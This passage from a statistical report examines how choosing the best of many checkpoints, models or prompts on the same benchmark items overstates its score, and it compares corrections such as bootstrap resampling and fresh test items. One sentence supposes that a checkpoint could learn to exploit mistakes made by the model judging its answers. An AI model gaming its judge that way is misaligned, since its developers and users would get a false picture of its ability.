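1. Subtract each column's average from that column.
2. Draw one standard normal number for each item, multiply the item's whole row by it, and average the rows. This gives K artificial scoring errors whose covariances match those in the table.
3. Record the largest of the K errors.
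4. Repeat several thousand times and average the results.

For each item, every candidate's answer gets the same random multiplier, which preserves the noise the candidates share. For the 20 equally good checkpoints, the result should be close to the true inflation of 1.83 points.

The simulation uses an estimated covariance matrix, as the investor does, but it needs a different kind of accuracy. *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* (Chatterjee, 2008) compares two sets of K normal variables with the same means. Each pair of candidates has a mean squared difference between their values in each set, and D is the largest discrepancy between the two sets over all pairs. The expected maxima then differ by at most √(D ln K). The bound does not involve the inverse of the covariance matrix.

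Two of the example's checkpoints disagree on about 48 of the 500 items, so the mean squared difference between their scores is 48/500², or 1.92 squared points. The number of disagreements in one table is typically off by six or seven, or about 14%. If the squared difference for every pair were 14% too high, Chatterjee's limit on the error would be 0.9 points. The actual error would be about 0.12 points, because the maximum grows with the square root of the squared differences, which would make the simulated inflation 7% too high.

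If every pairwise estimate is within 40% of the truth, the comparison theorem used earlier for unequal correlations implies that the simulated inflation lies between 1.4 and 2.2 points.

The contrast with a portfolio is clearest when two checkpoints answer almost every item the same way. The difference between their scores then has almost no variance, so the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue close to zero. Portfolio optimisation inverts the matrix, which turns that eigenvalue into a very large one. In the simulation, the second checkpoint has nearly the same error as the first, so it hardly changes the maximum. The simulation also works when there are more candidates than items.

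Adding near-copies cannot reduce the deduction either, because the expected maximum of a set of errors never falls when the set grows. Padding a search with average candidates lowers the threshold in the deflated Sharpe ratio, but it does not reduce the deduction here.

The simulation's main weakness is that it assumes all candidates are equally good. For the checkpoints with a true spread of 1.14 points, it deducts 1.8 points when the correct amount is 1.2. Treating the observed scores as the true accuracies and adding the artificial errors to them makes the deduction too small, at about 1.0 point. Noise makes the observed scores more spread out than the true accuracies, so the candidates look less closely matched than they were.

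### The effective number of candidates

Some analysts summarise correlated candidates by an effective number and then treat them as that many independent ones. A common choice is the participation ratio of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K:

(λ₁ + … + λ_K)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_K²).

It equals K when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when a single eigenvalue accounts for all the variance.

For 20 candidates with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 16.2, which consists almost entirely of shared noise, and nineteen of 0.2. This gives a participation ratio of 1.5. If a team rounded this up to two independent candidates and used the full standard error of 2.19 points, it would estimate the inflation as 2.19 × 0.56 = 1.2 points, a third below the true 1.8.

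Subtracting each item's average across the candidates beforehand removes this problem. Nineteen equal eigenvalues remain, so the effective number is 19. Multiplying the own noise of 0.98 points by κ_19 = 1.84 again gives an estimated inflation of 1.8 points.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) computes participation ratios for 22 AI benchmarks to find out how many different abilities each one measures, and compares them with a baseline from random-matrix theory. If every answer in a table of T tasks and N models were independent, the Marchenko–Pastur law would give eigenvalues with an average of 1 and an average square of 1 + N/T, so the participation ratio would be about TN/(T + N). For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 134 models, the observed value is 7.9 and the baseline is 105.7.

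Sha and Zhao's analysis does not show that the leaderboard's winner had only about eight chances to be lucky. They subtract each task's average, which removes the shared noise, but they leave each model's average in the table. Strong models pass more tasks than weak ones, and this real difference probably produces much of the largest component, which accounts for 34% of the variance. An estimate of luck has to remove this difference by subtracting each model's average too. Using 8 candidates instead of 134 would lower κ from 2.61 to 1.42 and cut the estimated inflation nearly in half.

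Sha and Zhao call their number an upper bound for screening and warn against reading it as a literal count. Correcting for answers being only right or wrong roughly halves it, and other ways of centring the table change it by up to a factor of four. The pool of models also matters, since Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, finds 1.88 effective dimensions in a suite of six benchmarks across all 458 models and 2.86 across the better half. These figures describe what benchmarks measure in a given population of models, not how much luck raised the best model's score.

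The random-matrix baseline would barely change a correction for selection. With 134 independent models and 500 tasks, the finite sample lowers the participation ratio from 134 to 106, but κ falls only 3%, from 2.61 to 2.53. A team that has the item-by-item scores can avoid these problems by simulating the maximum directly, without estimating an effective number of models.

### Resampling fewer items than the table has

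Xu and colleagues correct leaderboards with an m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of items, written n here. It resamples the items and selects a new winner each time:

1. Draw m items at random with replacement, where m is smaller than n, and keep every model's answer to each one.
2. Find the model with the highest score on those m items.
3. Subtract that model's score on all n items from its score on the m items.
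4. Average the result over many resamples and multiply by √(m/n).

The difference in step 3 estimates how much luck raised the score of the resample's winner. Scores on m items are noisier than scores on n items by a factor of √(n/m), so step 4 rescales the result to the full table.

The ordinary bootstrap draws n items for each resample, and it fails when several models are tied. Tied models have the same true score, but their scores in the table differ by about as much as the noise. The bootstrap treats these accidental gaps as real, so the model that leads the table wins too many resamples and the estimate of luck is too small. Drawing fewer than n items makes the resamples noisier, so the accidental gaps matter less. The investor's bootstrap fails for a different reason, which is that repeated months distort the inverse of the covariance matrix.

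For tied candidates with normal errors, one can calculate how much of the inflation the bootstrap finds. A resampled score contains the original own noise, with variance s², and new noise with variance s²n/m. The winner's lead comes from both in proportion to their variances, but step 3 counts only the new part. After rescaling, the estimated inflation is

κ_K s/√(1 + m/n).

With m = n, the bootstrap estimate is on average 1/√2, or 71%, of the true inflation. Xu and colleagues use m = n^0.9 by default, or 268 for 500 items, which raises the share to 81%. For the 20 equal checkpoints, subtracting this estimate would remove an average of 1.48 points of inflation and leave 0.35.

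Their simulations of two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% agree with this formula. With m = 268, the correction reduced the average error by 82%, from 1.23 to 0.22 points. With m = 41, it reduced the error by 96%, from 1.26 to 0.05 points.

When one model is truly ahead, very small resamples hide the real gap, so the bootstrap deducts too much. With true accuracies of 50% and 60%, where there is almost no inflation, it deducted 0.18 points with m = 268 and 0.82 with m = 41. No known rule finds the best m for a given leaderboard. In simulations with closely spaced models, any exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave an error within 8% of the lowest. When 100 models were exactly tied, the default's error was about 50% above the lowest.

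The proof that the bootstrap removes the main part of the inflation assumes that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true accuracy within each tier and gaps between tiers that stay fixed as the number of items grows. It also requires m/n to shrink towards zero, but 268/500 is more than half. Xu and colleagues present the exact tiers as an idealisation, and warn that when gaps in true accuracy are about as large as the noise, the bootstrap can remove too little inflation or too much.

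### Results on leaderboards

The 0.9-point deduction for the leading score on SWE-bench Verified is the average of the deductions for first and second place, because two models are tied for the lead. The deduction for first place alone would be 1.12 points. The deduction also depends on the exponent used to set m, and an exponent of 0.4 raises it to 1.91 points for first place. In all 14 benchmarks tested, the default exponent produced the smallest deduction of any exponent between 0.4 and 0.9.

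Even the 0.90-point deduction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in this leaderboard's top score during 2025. Across the 14 benchmarks, the deductions range from 0.09 points on a test with 988 prompts to 3.86 on one with 50 tasks.

To check the method without knowing the true accuracies, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into halves 200 times. They ranked the models and computed the deduction on one half, then scored the top-ranked model on the other. The deduction reduced the average absolute error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Using half the tasks makes these errors about √2 times as large as they would be on the full benchmarks.

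The correction reduced the error from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.83 to 3.22 on a 50-task instruction-following test. It deducted too much on average on 5 of the 14 benchmarks, most of all on the airline part of Tau2-Bench, where the error went from +4.35 to −1.59.

The table compares several corrections on the simulated leaderboards, giving the error in the winner's score in percentage points. The root mean squared error combines the average error with random variation.

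| Correction | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The half-split correction averages the gap between the two halves over 200 splits and multiplies it by √½ to match the full set of tasks. It removes nearly all the average error, but its deduction varies more across leaderboards than the m-out-of-N bootstrap's, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29.

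All the corrections leave a root mean squared error above 1.5 points, because none can detect whether the tasks as a whole happened to be easy. The m-out-of-N bootstrap removes 1.2 points of average error but increases the random part of the error from about 1.4 to 1.5 points.

Resampling single tasks also assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and letting tasks from the same repository vary together raises the first-place deduction only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, grouping tasks by type of problem raises the deduction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. The 1.05 figure is very rough because there are only three types, but it shows that resampling single tasks can miss much of the inflation when tasks are similar.

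### Fresh items and split samples

The winner's gain needs no deduction if it is measured on items that played no part in the choice. But the estimate is less precise, and if items are scarce, holding some back for this test also makes the choice worse. On 500 fresh items, the winner's accuracy has a standard error of 2.19 points. The standard error of its gain over the baseline is 1.39 points if the baseline answers the same items and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Measuring the gain to within 1 point with 95% confidence would then take about 3,700 fresh items.

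A team with no fresh items can choose a checkpoint on 250 of its 500 items and test it on the other 250. This raises the standard error of the gain to 1.96 points and makes the choice less reliable. With a true spread of 1.14 points, a checkpoint chosen on all 500 items is on average 1.6 points better than the group, while one chosen on 250 items is only 1.3 points better.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The team swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results. The team may choose a different checkpoint on each half, so the average describes the typical accuracy of a checkpoint chosen on 250 items. In this example, that is about 0.3 points below the true accuracy of the checkpoint the team would choose using all 500 items.

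Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulated experiments with two candidates and 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting estimated the selected candidate's true value with the least bias when the candidates were equal or close, while the uncorrected score was best when one was far ahead. Bootstrap methods often had the lowest mean squared error when the difference was moderate. They recommend choosing the candidate using the uncorrected scores on all the data, and a team that does so can still correct the number it reports.

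### Confidence intervals for the winner

Selection also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, uses this problem as its first example. If 20 equally good candidates have independent errors, the usual 95% interval around the best score contains the true value only 60% of the time. For the checkpoints, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 89%. It falls to about 79% for the gain over the baseline, because the comparison removes the shared noise but leaves the checkpoint-specific noise that inflates the best score.

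The simplest correction is to widen all 20 intervals until there is a 95% probability that they all contain their true values, including the winner's. A Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% error rate equally among the checkpoints, which widens the interval for a checkpoint's accuracy from ±4.3 to ±6.6 points.

Zrnic and Fithian developed the zoom correction to avoid widening the winner's interval to account for candidates that had no real chance of winning. It tests possible sets of true accuracies and allows more room for error around candidates far behind the best one, so most of the error rate is left for the serious competitors. The winner's interval is never wider than the simultaneous one and approaches the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows. The correction is valid whatever the correlation between candidates, even if it is unknown.

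In the checkpoint example, the interval stays at ±6.6 points because all 20 checkpoints have similar scores. Using the known correlation of 0.8 would narrow it to about ±5.8 points. Applying the method to gains over the baseline removes the shared noise and gives an interval of ±4.2 points around the reported gain of 1.8.

The zoom correction helps more on leaderboards with clearer gaps between models. Zrnic and Fithian used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, to find which models could be the true best at a 90% confidence level. When models were ranked by win rate, the zoom correction left six possible models, compared with nine for the simultaneous method. When they were ranked by Bradley–Terry score, a measure of strength that accounts for each model's opponents, it left one instead of two.

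*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) takes the identity of the winner as given. The winner's score must have beaten the others, so it follows a normal distribution with the lower part cut off. The estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution, so it is as likely to be too high as too low.

With independent errors, the correction deducts only 0.03 standard errors from the score of a winner that leads by two standard errors, and 0.3 from one that leads by one. If the lead is just 0.2 standard errors, it deducts 3.3, far more than the average inflation among 20 equal candidates. The confidence intervals also become much wider when the lead is small, and Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the intervals' expected length is infinite.

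Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which keeps the interval within a simultaneous one. It requires approximately normal errors with a covariance matrix that the team can estimate from the item table. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid intervals were stable but wider than necessary. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to every position in a ranking, since low-ranked candidates look worse than they are.

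Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report that adding a little randomness to the selection gives shorter intervals than existing methods and still picks candidates almost as good as the usual top-ranked ones.

### What each method needs and estimates

The last two columns give the average deduction for 20 checkpoints and 500 items, in percentage points. In the first of these columns, all the checkpoints are equally good, and the correct deduction is 1.83. In the second, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.14 points, and the correct deduction is 1.20.

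| Method | Needs | Estimates | Equal checkpoints | Unequal checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Scores, own noise and an assumed distribution of true accuracies | True accuracy of each candidate | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| Simulated maximum | Item table | Inflation if all candidates are equally good | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Item table and a choice of m (here 268) | Inflation of the top score | 1.48 | 1.22 |
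| Repeated half-splits | Item table | Inflation of the top score | 1.83 | 1.42 |
| Fresh items | Items not used for the choice | True accuracy of the winner | None needed | None needed |
| Zoom correction | Scores and limits on their errors | Range for the winner's true accuracy | Interval only | Interval only |
| Conditional or hybrid method | Scores, normal errors and their covariances | Winner's true accuracy, with a range | Depends on the lead | Depends on the lead |

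## Choosing a checkpoint from one training run

The corrections so far treat the candidates as an unordered list, but checkpoints come in order. Each one is the previous one after a little more training, so neighbouring checkpoints give mostly the same answers. True accuracy also tends to rise early in the run and then level off or fall.

The trend reduces inflation because the early checkpoints score too low to be chosen. If accuracy in the running example levelled off halfway through training, only the last ten of the 20 checkpoints could realistically score highest, and the inflation would be 1.5 points instead of 1.8. The trend also makes the group average a poor target for shrinkage, because it includes early checkpoints that nobody would release. A smooth curve through the scores would be a better target.

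### Saving more often

A team that saves ten times as often has ten times as many candidates, but most of them are near-copies. Suppose all checkpoints are equally good, and that the own noise changes in small independent steps from one save to the next, like a random walk. Looking back from the last checkpoint, the others' leads over it then form a random walk that starts at zero. If the walk has m steps and an end-to-end standard deviation of D, its highest point averages

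D × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√m)/√(2πm),

which approaches 0.80D as m grows.

In the example, the noise in the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.39 points. If that figure applies to the first and last checkpoints of the run, the best of 20 checkpoints leads the last one by 0.9 points on average. Saving ten times as often raises the lead only to 1.0 points, and saving even more often could not raise it above 1.1. If each checkpoint's own noise were independent instead, saving ten times as often would raise the lead from 1.8 to 2.7 points.

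Real checkpoints probably fall between these two cases. A small change in the weights can flip the answers to borderline questions, so even adjacent checkpoints have some noise they don't share. A team with the item-by-item scores doesn't have to guess, because the simulated maximum uses the correlations in those scores.

### Item noise, decoding noise and training noise

A checkpoint's score can be high by luck, because of which items are in the benchmark or which answers the checkpoint generates. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise; this report uses the terms item noise and decoding noise. Decoding noise occurs because language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same checkpoint can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

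Let p_i be the probability that a checkpoint answers item i correctly. If it answers each of n items m times, the law of total variance gives

variance of the score = [variance of p_i across items + average of p_i(1 − p_i)/m]/n.

Repeated answers reduce only the second term. The first term falls only if the team adds items, and Wang points out that rerunning a model on the same fixed set cannot measure it directly.

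Decoding noise matters for selection because it is independent across checkpoints, so all of it is own noise. Suppose p_i(1 − p_i) averages 0.08 in the running example. A single pass over the 500 items then has 1.26 points of decoding noise, which combines in quadrature with the 0.98 points of own noise already present to give 1.60 points. This raises the inflation of the best of 20 from 1.8 to 3.0 points. With eight answers per item, the inflation would be 2.0 points.

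A team could also choose a checkpoint from a single pass and then rerun only the winner on the same items. That would remove the luck from decoding, about 1.9 of the 3.0 points, but leave the 1.1 points that come from the items. Testing the winner on fresh items would remove both, because the winner would also have to generate new answers.

Neither step deals with training noise, the variation a team would see if it repeated the whole run with a new random seed. The seed usually determines the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model generates while it trains. A run can turn out well by chance and produce a checkpoint that is better on both fresh and previously used items. That advantage is real, but the next run with the same method may not reproduce it.

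Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to understand implied meaning. In their main results, the trained model scored an average of 5.5 points higher than the original model on three benchmarks. Over three independent training runs, the average gain was 4.9 points. On Ludwig, a test of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, the gain was 3.8 points in the main results and averaged 2.4 points over the three runs. The three runs' Ludwig scores had a standard deviation of 1.29 points, although all three trained models answered the same items and always picked the most likely next word.

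Verma (2026) says in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a single training run cannot support a claim of a two-point accuracy gain. Verma also retracts an earlier claim, based on one seed, that a compressed number format did not reduce quality.

The noise that matters depends on what a team claims:

| Claim | Stays fixed | Must vary in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "This checkpoint gets 63% on this benchmark" | Weights and items | Generated answers |
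| "This checkpoint is 3 points better than our old model" | Weights of both models | Items and answers |
| "Our method gains 3 points" | Training method and rule for choosing a checkpoint | Training runs, items and answers |

The claim "our method gains 3 points" is about what someone else would gain by training a new model with that method. Testing one excellent checkpoint would not establish that claim, even with a million fresh test items.

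### Seventy-five fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues measured how much the choice of checkpoint affects the score in 75 fine-tuning runs. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most runs used mathematics problems while the rest used commonsense questions. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run, and generated answers by always taking the most likely next word, so there was no decoding noise. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points above the worst.

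That spread suggests there is a lot to gain by choosing well. To find out, they took 60 mathematical runs with complete records, chose a checkpoint on separate validation examples, and compared it with the final checkpoint on test items. They tried three rules:

- **Accuracy** keeps the checkpoint with the most right answers.
- **Agreement** keeps the one that most often gives the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, so it doesn't need to know the right answers.
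- **Validation loss** keeps the one that assigns the highest probability to the words of the reference answers.

The table shows the average gain over the final checkpoint, in points of test accuracy.

| Rule | 32 examples | 128 examples | All 305–313 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.31 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.70 |

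With all the validation examples, choosing by accuracy gained 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). An overlapping analysis of 81 runs gave −0.01 points (−0.27 to 0.24). These intervals allow for an average gain of up to about a third of a point, but they also show that a spread of 3.5 points can produce almost no usable gain. With only 32 examples, choosing by accuracy probably did slightly worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

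Extra examples improved selection by accuracy and by agreement, which suggests that noise was part of their problem. They hardly improved selection by validation loss, whose errors are mostly systematic because assigning a high probability to a reference answer isn't the same as generating a correct one. This makes validation loss a weak baseline, which can make a gain look large. Choosing by accuracy beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points, which a paper could fairly report as an improvement, but keeping the final checkpoint would have gained 0.70 of those points.

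Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 new commonsense runs, with a protocol they fixed before training. Choosing by accuracy on 1,024 validation questions gained 0.09 points over the final checkpoint (−0.06 to 0.22). On 12 of the earlier runs, with 1,024 school mathematics questions, the gain was 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34. Results also varied between setups. Of the 19 combinations of model, data and training settings in the main analysis, 9 gained from choosing by accuracy and 10 lost.

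In the study's split-half test, the overstatement was 1.29 points (1.01 to 1.59). For agreement, it was 0.31 points. Agreement never uses the right answers, but the most common answer is often the right one, so a checkpoint that is lucky on these items tends to score well on both agreement and accuracy.

Two rough checks support the view that the apparent gain was noise. First, the best checkpoint led the final one by 0.97 points on the full set of test items. If that lead were pure noise, halving the items should multiply it by √2 to give 1.37 points, close to the 1.33-point lead on the half used for picking. Second, the size of the overstatement fits the running example. With 11 equally good checkpoints, an overstatement of 1.29 points implies own noise of about 0.8 points. The example's own noise would be 0.85 points on 660 items, the size of each half of GSM8K, which most of the runs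 used.

### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Scores tend to vary more between checkpoints than in ordinary fine-tuning, which makes choosing a checkpoint more tempting and potentially more useful.

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking.

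Selection on 36 questions would produce falls of that size. At an accuracy of 55.6%, the standard error is 8.3 points. With 20 equally good checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the highest score would be about 7 points too high. Verma now uses such small sets only as a rough check during training and chooses checkpoints using 500 questions per dataset.

Two larger evaluations of this model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Random variation in the questions drawn could not plausibly explain this gap. Verma suspects differences in the evaluation itself, such as the data split, the description of the search tool or the code that extracts answers, and leaves the average unresolved. The same version of the agent ranked first in both evaluations. A correction for selection assumes that every score comes from the same test procedure, so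 it cannot correct this discrepancy.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared five rules for choosing among ten checkpoints. They trained three models of up to a billion parameters on three datasets, with three seeds each, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks. Their own rule selects the checkpoint with the highest reward on the training questions on which the model was least certain. It scored best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons.

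Their published results are less clear when averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data. The figures are differences in points from the last checkpoint.

| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math and OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on validation questions | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Reward on uncertain training questions | +1.5 | +0.2 | +2.8 |

The new rule has a setting, the percentage of questions that count as uncertain, and Nguyen and colleagues chose its value for each model and training set by accuracy on MATH-500. The setting only affects which checkpoint is picked, so tuning it this way comes close to choosing the checkpoint on MATH-500, and the 1.5-point gain on that benchmark is therefore somewhat inflated. On Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which were not used for tuning, the gain was 0.2 points. The largest gain was on AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems,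 and one combination of model and training set accounted for more than a third of it. The validation rule scored 0.2 points below the last checkpoint across all 36 comparisons, much as in the fine-tuning study.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) is unusual in showing how its results depend on the choice of checkpoint. It compares four ways of deciding where a model should branch off and try alternative solutions during training. Two of them are new and two are baselines. With three models and two subjects, mathematics and programming, this makes 24 training runs. The researchers tested each run every 20 steps and scored it in three ways:

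- at the single checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks, which the main results use;
- at a separate best checkpoint for each benchmark, so that one row of results can combine three different models;
- at a fixed step, the same for every method in a group.

Separate peaks raised the average by 0.52 points over the single best checkpoint. Compared with the fixed step, they added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. These figures imply that the single best checkpoint scored about 1.3 points above the fixed step. Some of that gain may be real, since a model can get worse if training continues too long. But the researchers chose and scored checkpoints on the same problems, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain is real and how much is luck.

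The main conclusion still holds, because the baselines gained slightly more from the use of peak scores than the new methods did. One of the new methods led the mathematics average on all three models under every rule. Smaller differences changed with the rule. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. On another model's programming tests, a new method led at the best checkpoint, but a baseline led at the fixed step. All three rules use the same training runs, so agreement between them gives no information about training noise.

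Park and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions to choose a checkpoint. They saved a checkpoint after every training step, up to about 90 in a run, and kept the one with the most right answers, or the later one if two tied. None of these questions appear in the four benchmarks, so the number of checkpoints doesn't inflate the benchmark scores. The procedure can still miss the best checkpoint, because the model that judged the answers during training also judged them for selection. A checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have an advantage.

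### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a team can average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on the common problem of predicting from small models which of two training choices will work better at a larger scale. Averaging the scores of checkpoints near the end of training improved the share of correct predictions by 2.4% across 30 tasks, and it helped on all but two. It also improved predictions when a training run stopped early. According to the paper, averaging reduces the noise between checkpoints but not other kinds of training noise, such as the effect of a new seed.

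*Olmo 3* (2025) used the noise between checkpoints to decide which benchmarks to trust. The developers scored the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, along with 10 other models trained with similar computing power, and compared the variation between checkpoints with the differences between models. They then replaced 1,000-item subsets with full test sets where they could. They also dropped some benchmarks with two possible answers, such as BoolQ, because models tended to swing between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other.

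Averaging scores also reduces inflation. Suppose the example's 20 checkpoints form four groups of five neighbours, and the team picks the group with the best average. If the own noise is independent, each average has own noise of 0.98/√5 = 0.44 points. The best of the four averages is then too high by 0.44 × κ₄, or 0.45 points, compared with 1.8 for the best single checkpoint. If neighbours share much of their noise, averaging removes less of it. The average describes a typical checkpoint in the group, so the team still has to decide which one to release. If the team always reports the average of the last five checkpoints, it makes no choice, so there is no inflation.

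Averaging the checkpoints' weights is different because it produces a new model, which can be better or worse than the checkpoints that went into it and needs its own test. Each average a team tries counts as another candidate.

### The best of 20 against the last of a baseline

Suppose a paper reports the best of 20 checkpoints for its new method and the last checkpoint for a baseline, but the two methods are identical. The table gives the average gain the paper would report, in points. In the first column of results, all checkpoints have the same true accuracy. In the second, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.14 points, as in the earlier example, and the baseline's last checkpoint has average true accuracy.

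| Comparison | Equal checkpoints | Unequal checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Best against last, on the selection set | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Best against last, on fresh items | 0 | 1.6 |
| Best against best, 20 checkpoints each | 0 | 0 |
| Last against last | 0 | 0 |

Testing on fresh items doesn't make the comparison fair when checkpoints differ in quality. The chosen checkpoint really is 1.6 points better than the baseline's last one, but the gain comes from choosing, and the baseline would have gained just as much if the researchers had chosen its checkpoint the same way. In practice, the last checkpoint is often among the better ones, so the real advantage may be much smaller than 1.6 points, as it was in Chang and colleagues' runs.

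If *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* had scored its own methods at each benchmark's peak and the baselines at the fixed step, its average lead would have grown by 1.71 points without any change to the models.

Comparing each method's best checkpoint is fair only if both methods have the same number of checkpoints to choose from. If the new method has 20 equally good checkpoints and the baseline has 5, the new method gains 0.98 × (κ₂₀ − κ₅), or 0.7 points, just from having more checkpoints. A method whose scores vary more between checkpoints also gains more from choosing the best one, even if its average is no higher. A baseline score copied from an earlier paper may come from a different rule for choosing the checkpoint.

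Comparing both methods at the same step avoids selection, but someone still has to choose the step. In one of Verma's comparisons, the COMBO method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40 but never completed the 100 steps, over which the GSPO method reached the highest training reward. Verma recommends fixing the measure and the training budget before the comparison, and using accuracy on separate questions as the main measure because training reward can rise while accuracy falls.

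Even with a fair rule for choosing the checkpoint, scores vary between training runs. If their standard deviation is 1.29 points, as Park and colleagues found on Ludwig, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This equals the inflation from choosing the best of 20, but testing on fresh items doesn't reduce it. With five runs of each method, it would fall to 0.8 points, and a measured gain of 3 points would then be good evidence that the method itself is better.

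## Prompt searches that reuse the same evaluation items

In a prompt search, a language model proposes a new version of a prompt, a program scores it on a set of items, and the next versions start from whichever prompt scored best. This often continues for dozens of rounds on the same items. Earlier scores therefore affect which prompts are tried next, whereas a training run saves its checkpoints regardless of their scores.

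This breaks the assumption, used in the formulas for fixed candidates, that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. If a prompt descends from a lucky winner, or was written to fix mistakes on particular items, its score can be too high even if it is never compared with another prompt. K also no longer has a clear meaning, because different luck in round one would have led to different prompts in round ten.

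### How much noise an adaptive search can exploit

Suppose a team answers 500 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. It submits 500 such lists of answers and receives a score for each. The best single list will score about 56.8%, which is the expected 50% plus κ_500 = 3.04 standard errors of 2.24 points each.

The team can do much better by using all the scores. It reverses every list that scored below 50%, so the lists now beat chance on these questions by 1.8 points on average. It then takes a majority vote of the 500 lists on each question. The combined answers score about 79% on the same questions and 50% on new ones.

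With k lists and n questions, the gain from the best single list is proportional to √(ln k/n), while the gain from the vote is proportional to √(k/n) as long as k is well below n. The second expression is the square root of a concentration ratio, as in the portfolio problem. The vote weights each list positively or negatively according to its luck, much as an optimiser buys lucky assets and shorts unlucky ones. Most prompt searches keep or rewrite whole prompts and exploit far less of the noise than the vote does, so neither expression predicts their inflation and researchers have to measure it.

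### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on the selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's score with its accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

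The main study followed a plan fixed in advance and ran each setting eight times. The questions the model had answered wrongly came from a separate pool, so the search used the selection set only to choose which instruction to keep. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). All figures are in percentage points, and the true gain is the gain over the starting instruction on the 600 unused items.

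| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

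So the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points although the instruction got no better. On TREC, a larger selection set also led to better instructions, but on GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

Much of the inflation comes from accepting bad rewrites. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on unused items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, depending on the setting. Suppose a rewrite is truly 1.39 points worse than the current instruction, and the noise in the difference between their scores also has a standard deviation of 1.39 points, as it does for two checkpoints in the running example. The loop accepts this rewrite about one time in six, and the measured gain in those cases averages 0.7 points, which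 is 2.1 points above the true change.

Each accepted rewrite adds its own overstatement to the existing inflation. With 16 items, inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20.

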